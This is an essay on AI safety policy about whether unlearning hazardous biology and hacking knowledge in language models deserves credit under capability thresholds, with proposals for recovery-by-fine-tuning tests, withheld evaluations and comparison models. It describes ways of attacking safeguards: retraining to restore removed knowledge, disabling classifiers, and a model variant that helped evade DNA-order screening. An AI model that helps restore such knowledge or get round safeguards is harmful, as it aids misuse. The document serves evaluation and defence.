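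In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Some had access to language models and the rest had only the internet. They all attempted hands-on tasks modelled on recovering a virus from its genetic material. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Some observers took this to confirm that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, while others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

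*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, found when they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a suitable method for joining them, and then join them in the laboratory. The two choices require no manual skill, so a language model should help most with them.

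The original analysis counted participants as successful at the first choice if the pieces they requested included the right ones. But many had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the results by what each person used in their last attempt. The table covers the 60 people in the language-model group who requested any materials.

| Stage | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
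|---|---|---|
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | 56 (assumed) | 29 |
| Produced the right result | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

According to the original figures, nearly everyone had a sound plan, but most failed when doing the lab work. The revised figures show that 31 of the 48 people who failed had the wrong pieces or the wrong method before manual skill could make a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the more consequential mistakes.

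The overall success rate is the share of people with a workable plan multiplied by the share of those who could carry it out:

$$\frac{12}{60} = \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} \approx 0.48 \times 0.41$$

If every participant had received perfect advice and the second factor had stayed the same, about 25 people would have succeeded. If worse advice had halved the first factor, only about six would have. Both numbers are rough. The people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. If so, those who planned badly would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore present 41% as an upper bound on the success rate.

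This gives some support to removing knowledge, because it suggests that correct advice matters and that novices will do worse with a model that can't give it. But people with only the internet did about as well as people with a model, so making the mid-2025 models worse would have hindered novices very little if they had turned to the internet instead. The case for removal is stronger for newer models, whose advice is more often right.

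The kind of knowledge also matters. To choose the pieces, a participant had to examine DNA sequences that the organisers supplied and know how biologists commonly join them, which is ordinary molecular biology. A model made to unlearn papers on dangerous pathogens would probably keep this knowledge, and removing it too would leave the model of little use to most working biologists. The laboratory result supports the idea that a lack of knowledge limits novices, but this knowledge is a poor target for unlearning.

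How an unlearned model fails could also matter. A novice who gets a confident wrong answer may lose weeks following it, whereas one who is told that the model lacks the information will probably look elsewhere. Confident errors would hinder misuse more, but they would also mislead honest users, so a developer could not reasonably rely on them as a protection.

For biology, a fall in WMDP score to near chance gives moderate support to the claim that a model lacks the capability. It is good evidence that the model can't supply certain facts from memory, provided other tests have shown that the knowledge is gone. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark does not directly evaluate a model's ability to assist with biological threats, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. The lower score supports a rating below the threshold only if an attacker is held back by not knowing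 those facts and can't easily find them elsewhere. A threshold for help to novices also covers planning and troubleshooting, and a model may remain good at both after unlearning the facts.

### Why hacking depends on general coding ability

To find a flaw in a program, a person reads the code, works out what it assumes about its input, and looks for cases where the assumption fails. For example, a program might reserve space for 100 characters and never check whether a user has typed more. Programmers reason the same way when they fix ordinary bugs. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to turn the failure into something they control, which can take several steps, with testing and correction after each. This requires some specialised knowledge, but also planning, debugging and persistence, which AI developers work hard to improve in their models because paying customers want them.

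A model also needs to remember less for hacking than for biology, because it can usually read the target's code, which supplies many of the facts that unlearning might have removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of training documents. Coding ability is broad, and models learn it from an enormous amount of material, so the researchers' explanation gives little reason to expect filtering to work as well for hacking.

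### Anthropic's attempts to hold hacking ability down

Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability relative to its other skills during training. When it announced the model in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but it did not describe the method or report how much difference the method made.

The available comparisons suggest a small effect. In Anthropic's release chart, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the two models' cyber ability to be similar, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. A flat score from a better model could mean that the effort prevented an improvement. Checking this would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort, and Anthropic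 has published no such comparison.

The reduction did not visibly change the model's classification. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 launched under AI Safety Level 3, the same tier of protections as Opus 4.6. The reduction probably could not have changed the tier, because Anthropic appears to assess hacking separately from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it did for Opus 5. Anthropic also did not treat the reduction as a substitute for safeguards. It released Opus 4.7 with a system that automatically detects and blocks high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply to a verification programme for legitimate work.

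Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, describes a milder measure for the next two Opus models, stating that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Even so, CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 without its safeguards could reproduce nearly 80% of previously discovered flaws in real open-source projects from a high-level description. With the safeguards on, the rate was 1%. Avoiding cyber training had left the ability largely in place, and the safeguards provided most of the protection.

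Opus 5 went further. The table compares it with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that is stronger at hacking, all with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw, as a share of about 830 targets in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Built a complete exploit, number of the same targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for a version of the Firefox browser, in 250 attempts | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
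| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. This fits the idea that finding flaws is close to ordinary code reading, while exploiting them needs something more specialised. But exploitation also improved without targeted training, and Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the gains to general capability improvements. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them.

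These results are limited evidence about unlearning, because leaving out practice tasks is much less drastic than removing knowledge, and the model's general training presumably still included a good deal about security. Thorough removal might have lowered the scores in the table, but it would have had to extend to the coding ability behind them, which also makes Opus 5 useful to programmers.

Anthropic based Opus 5's safeguards on how well the model performed. Because it outperformed Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 in some areas, the company applied safeguards for ordinary users similar to those on Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model at the time. Anthropic did not relax these safeguards to account for its decision to avoid cyber training. This seems the right approach to unlearning too, since a developer's efforts to limit a capability matter only as far as they change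 what the model can do.

In cybersecurity, multiple-choice scores are very weak evidence of whether a model that lacks knowledge also lacks capability. When RMU lowered Yi-34B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions to near chance, the model could no longer answer questions about attacks, but the test did not measure whether it could find a flaw in a program it could read. A drop from 72 to 35 on such a test would therefore be almost no evidence that a model had fallen below a threshold for hacking. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that the model fails against real software even when skilled testers try to make it succeed.

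## What a framework should verify before it gives credit

Neither the European Union nor California tells developers what to prove before they count unlearning towards a threshold. But both have relevant rules, and a procedure for checking unlearning can borrow much from them.

### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose another way, and the European Commission's enforcement begins on August 2, 2026. The Institute also reproduces the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and which covers the most advanced models. The chapter does not mention unlearning, but its general requirements are demanding.

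Developers who sign the Code must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. They must define risk tiers in terms of capability and leave a safety margin in case testing is weak or mitigations fail. Their mitigations must withstand fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. A company therefore can't rate the 35-point model on ordinary prompts alone if the relevant attackers could retrain the model.

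The Code's definition of a model favours the no-credit position. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced version with few or no mitigations. Unlearning would probably count as a mitigation, because the Code's examples include filtering training data and end with an open category for emerging methods. The version with few or no mitigations would then be the 72-point copy. But the definition allows for context, and a developer could still cite unlearning when arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

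One exemption lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous capability, and the developer must know of no difference that could materially raise the risk. If the two models have about the same general ability, unlearning could lower the new model's dangerous-capability score enough to meet the benchmark condition. But dangerous knowledge that someone can restore is a difference that could materially raise the risk, so a framework should rule out the exemption for unlearned models.

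California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The sections on frameworks and reports, as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, do not mention unlearning either. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies mitigations based on the results, and uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations. The law follows the usual two stages but lets the developer decide what belongs in each. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch".

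SB 53 puts some limits on that freedom. It bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that published the score of 35 but left out the 72 might break the law, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025). A check written into the framework is therefore harder to drop than one kept as internal practice. Unlearning also can't take a model outside the law, because coverage depends on training computation and revenue, not on test scores.

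In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and colleagues describe the division of labour behind SB 53, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. For unlearning, the government has no agreed standard to verify against, though that could change. In November 2026 Gavin Newsom's office published *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, which recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not yet law.

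### Testing with the protections removed

For safeguards other than unlearning, testers already have a good way to see what a model can do without them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with several sets of safeguards. In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers. Another was "railfree", which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* defines as having neither system-level guardrails nor learned refusals. The remaining variants had the full production safeguards.

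Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra variants with and without classifiers exposed a fault on a test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused every request even without classifiers, but the first Astra variant without them refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The production variants had blocked all the requests throughout, so testers who saw only those would have missed the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to test protections individually as well as in combination.

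Developers can switch a classifier off and back on without changing the model's weights, but they can't do the same with unlearning. Testing the copy saved before unlearning shows only what the model used to know, and retraining the released copy may teach it something new. A framework needs both measurements, plus a way to tell whether retraining recovered old knowledge or added new knowledge.

### Two scores and a withheld test

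The developer should first report the scores from before and after unlearning, using the same tests and the same elicitation effort. A reviewer who sees only a score of 35 may think the model never knew much biology. If the report also shows that the model scored 72 before unlearning, the reviewer can ask what caused the 37-point drop. The Code already requires something close to this. In its report to the EU's AI Office, a developer must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and show how scores differ across versions.

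The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reading such samples is an easy way to check unlearning. A model that answers every question with the same letter, as some models in Diamant and colleagues' study probably did, scores badly regardless of what knowledge its weights contain. A reviewer would notice this pattern within a few dozen answers, but five are too few, so a framework should require more.

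Some of the tests should be hidden from the unlearning team. The Code counts keeping test data out of training as a mark of a sound evaluation, but unlearning needs a stricter rule, because engineers can target a tested subject without training on any of the questions. A separate group should write the hidden tests from its own account of how an attacker would proceed, and run them once, on the final version. If the engineers see a score after every attempt, they will gradually fit their method to the hidden questions too.

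Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score from 72 to 35 on the familiar test but only from 70 to 58 on the withheld one. The engineers have mostly removed what the familiar test measures. The score on the withheld test should decide the rating, and any further attempt at unlearning would need to be tested with new questions.

### Practical tasks, with documents supplied

Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how well a model can plan, troubleshoot or find flaws in code, so the developer should also test the unlearned model on practical work. The Code's methods include task-based evaluations and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. SecureBio's assessment combined question sets with multi-step computer tasks, and its virologists questioned the model themselves.

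One of SecureBio's tasks shows why the choice of test matters for unlearning. The model had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published baselines in some cases. A model that had unlearned the papers' contents might do almost as well, because the test supplies the papers and they contain much of the information needed.

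Testers should therefore run each practical task twice, first without documents and then with papers an attacker could plausibly find. If the documents lift the model above the threshold, the developer should compare its results with those of people who have the same documents but no model. If the model would substantially help those people, its rating should stay above the threshold, even if it remembers little without the documents.

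### A budget fixed before the tests

The developer should write down the attacker's budget before anyone tries to restore the knowledge, so that the developer can't later choose a budget too small to restore it.

The Code tells developers to match the abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios but sets no budget for retraining a model. It does set a budget for outsiders who try to steal a model. These "non-state external threats" are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A group that can afford such a theft can probably also afford some fine-tuning afterwards. The thieves' budget is far above the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed a novice, so one model may need two retraining budgets, one for thieves and one for novices.

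SB 53 makes it harder to change the budget later. When a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that put the budget in its framework and then cut it after an awkward result would have to explain the cut publicly.

### Enough attacks, at enough settings

Testers should try prompts, fine-tuning and edits to the model, and vary the settings of each. One model in Rosati and colleagues' experiments barely changed at the lowest learning rate but scored above 60% on the biology test at the next rate up.

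Testers should also repeat each attack. In the same experiments, attacks on a model unlearned with the gradient difference method took an average of 223 steps at one learning rate, with a spread of 248 between runs. A single run could have made the model look either fragile or very durable. The developer should report the attacker's best run alongside the average, because an attacker can also try more than once.

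Whether the recovery cost should include failed runs depends on whether other people can reuse the result. Suppose each run costs $50 and an attacker needs 15 of them to find a setting that works. The first attacker pays $750. If that person publishes the setting, the next one pays $50, and if that person publishes the restored weights, everyone else pays almost nothing. It is therefore fair to include the full search in the recovery cost for stolen weights, but the cost of the cheapest successful run is a better guide for published weights.

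Testers should also show that their attacks work. They can run them on a model whose unlearning other researchers have already reversed, such as one treated with RMU. If they can't recover the hazardous knowledge from that model, their failure to recover it from the new one is almost no evidence that the unlearning worked.

### A model that never saw the material

To tell whether fine-tuning restores hazardous knowledge or teaches it anew, the developer needs a comparison model trained in the same way but without the hazardous material. Testers fine-tune both models identically and plot their scores against the amount of fine-tuning. If the unlearned model's scores rise much faster, it probably still contained the knowledge. If both models' scores rise at the same rate, unlearning has worked about as well as leaving the material out of training.

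Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a comparison model trained without the hazardous material. The idea comes from research, including Lee and colleagues' work on distillation and the standard of equal effort in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. For a frontier model, it would require a second full training run, which few companies would pay for. A developer could instead train two smaller models, one with the material and one without, and apply its unlearning method to the first. That would test the method but not the large model. Deeb and Roger's approach, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on unrelated ones, needs no comparison model and works at any size, but only for facts.

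### Outside testers who can train the weights

The Code requires qualified independent testers for most models it covers. Evaluation teams should receive, where appropriate, the model's activations and gradients (the signals that guide training), the version with the fewest mitigations, and information about the training data. For unlearning, a framework should also let them fine-tune the released copy. Independent testers can measure refusals by sending prompts, but they need to change the weights to find out whether someone who stole them could recover the knowledge.

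Testers also need time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, three working weeks later. The updated launch candidates arrived on November 6, which left a week to test them. Three weeks was enough for SecureBio to find the refusal problem with tests it had already built. A search for the easiest way to restore unlearned knowledge has no natural stopping point and would probably need longer.

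In a survey of experts reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), depending on the area of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. The question covered audits in general, but an audit that includes retraining the model requires more of a developer.

How independent the testers were and what access they had should also be public. An outside team's failure to restore the removed knowledge means much less if the team could only send prompts. SecureBio, for example, discloses which configurations it could use, states in its public report if its access was insufficient, and takes no funding that depends on its results.

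### Credit by access, with an end date

The developer should state the credit separately for prompts, hosted fine-tuning, stolen weights and published weights, because how hard it is to recover the removed knowledge depends on the type of access. The Code supports this by requiring mitigations that suit how the developer releases the model. The original copy, from before unlearning, should have its own entry because the Code requires the developer to keep it secure until the weights are published or securely deleted, unless a more capable model is already available to download.

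The credit should also expire. Under the Code, a developer must describe the foreseeable conditions in which its argument for acceptable risk would fail, and update its report if they arise. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what they can do, what they tend to do and what they have access to) are unchanged. That exception makes little sense for unlearning, because recovering the removed knowledge can become easier even if the model doesn't change.

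Six months is a sensible limit for unlearning credit too, with a shorter one where the recovery cost only just exceeds the attacker's budget. Some events should force a new test sooner:

- further training or compression of the model
- new tools, or looser limits on a fine-tuning service
- a published attack that defeats the same unlearning method
- a new public dataset that makes the subject easier to teach
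- theft of the weights

When the developer makes the change itself, it should finish the test before customers get the new version, as the Code already requires for deliberate changes that call for a new report. Expiry can't protect people from weights that are already public, so for those weights the original margin has to be large enough to last.

### An example with invented numbers

These figures are invented and differ from those in the earlier case. Suppose the threshold is 50, and a model scores 68 before unlearning and 30 afterwards. Testers fine-tune the unlearned model on hazardous material at two budgets. They also fine-tune a comparison model, which had never seen the material and also starts at 30, at the larger budget.

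| Spent on fine-tuning | Unlearned model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| $100 | 41 | Not tested |
| $1,000 | 55 | 52 |

The recovered fractions, meaning the shares of the lost score that fine-tuning brings back, are

$$F_{100} = \frac{41-30}{68-30} \approx 0.29 \qquad F_{1000} = \frac{55-30}{68-30} \approx 0.66$$

The second measure, by which two thirds of the knowledge seems to have survived, may mostly reflect new teaching. The comparison model had nothing to recover, yet it gained 22 points from the same $1,000, so new teaching could explain 22 of the unlearned model's 25 points, or 88%. The other three could easily be noise, because the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% on a 300-question test is about four points.

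The testers could learn more about hidden knowledge from the $100 result, because so little training can teach a model less. If the comparison model had reached only 32 with $100 of training, most of the unlearned model's 11-point gain would probably have come from knowledge it still held. If the comparison model had also reached 41, the testers would have no sign of hidden knowledge. They should have trained both models at both budgets.

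The unlearned model crosses the threshold for $1,000 or less. If its score rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, it passes 50 at about $440. An attacker gets the same capability whether the gain comes from recovered biology knowledge or new learning.

Under full credit, the developer rates the released model at 30 and applies the ordinary protections. A careful supporter would give full credit only to a closed model whose weights stay secure. Under no credit, the developer rates the model at 68 and presents unlearning as a safeguard. The $1,000 result shows that this safeguard is weak against anyone who can retrain the model.

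If credit depends on recovery cost, it should vary with the attacker's access to the model. A novice with $30,000 could restore the hazardous knowledge if the weights were published or stolen, so the model would count as above the threshold in either case. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service could also bring it above the threshold, unless the service blocked such training or the developer repeated the unlearning on every fine-tuned copy. The table doesn't show whether people who can only type prompts could do the same. The developer could earn credit for that kind of access if prompts and supplied documents never brought the model to 50 within the attacker's budget.

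The never-trained model would also fail the recovery test for published weights, because it reaches 52 for the same money. In this example, unlearning has done nearly all it can, and the released weights are still too easy to make dangerous. If the unlearned model's score had risen much faster than the never-trained model's, a better unlearning method might have helped. Since it did not, the developer needs different safeguards or a closed release.

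### What the checks would cost

A developer could object that these checks cost more than the safeguards they would replace. Fine-tuning is fairly cheap, at least for models of the sizes researchers have tested. The expensive parts are expert time, human trials and the comparison model. Training the larger gpt-oss model a second time would cost about $4 million at the price assumed earlier, but training a pair of models the size of those O'Brien and colleagues trained would cost only a small fraction of that.

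The Code offers a fair way to limit the burden, which is to test a mitigation more deeply the more the developer's argument depends on it. A company that keeps its classifiers and security at the level required for the original model can treat unlearning as an extra safeguard and test it lightly. Only a company that wants to drop those protections would have to pay for the full procedure, and it would save money by dropping them.

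These checks could favour large companies. The Code lets smaller ones ask the AI Office for support or resources, and shared tests and comparison models would help more. A small company that still couldn't afford the checks could use the original score at no further cost.

### The danger of a restored model

A successful recovery test produces a model above the threshold. This usually adds little danger for the developer, because it probably still has the model from before unlearning. But fine-tuning on concentrated hazardous material could raise some of the restored model's skills past their original level, and someone has to assemble that material.

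Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's machines, under the security the original model requires, and deleting the restored weights once they have the scores. The Code allows outside testers to work on the developer's premises or hardware, so the developer doesn't have to send them the weights. Testers can stop as soon as a model crosses the threshold, since a higher score wouldn't change the rating. They can also do much of the exploratory work on a harmless subject that was unlearned by the same method, and save the hazardous material for a short final test.

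The public report should give the design, budget and result of each attack but leave out the training data and exact settings. SB 53 permits redactions for public safety if the developer describes and justifies them and keeps the unredacted version for five years. Authorized reviewers can then check the redacted details.

If a company has deleted the original and trains only small models, the restored copy may be the most dangerous model it has ever held. It would be safer to leave such tests to an outside body with better security, or to give up the credit.

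### What a failed attack shows

Even a careful test can miss an attack, and critics can reasonably ask why failure should count as evidence at all. It counts to the extent that the testers would probably have succeeded if a cheap attack existed. Suppose earlier failures of unlearning make it 80% likely that someone could restore a new model cheaply, and that the testers would find a way 60% of the time when one exists. If they find nothing, the probability that a cheap attack exists is still

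$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 0.62$$

If the testers would succeed 95% of the time, the same failure would lower it to about 17%. Both success rates are made up, and nobody knows the real rate for a new unlearning method. Testers can estimate it roughly by trying their attacks on models from which other researchers have already recovered knowledge, but a new method may hide knowledge in a way those attacks weren't designed to find.

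If the developer's own staff fail to recover the hazardous knowledge after a week of one kind of fine-tuning, the unlearning should earn almost no credit. If several independent teams fail despite having the weights and a record of breaking earlier methods, that could justify some credit for attackers with much smaller budgets than theirs. If the testers do recover the knowledge within the budget, the model is above the threshold for attackers with that kind of access.
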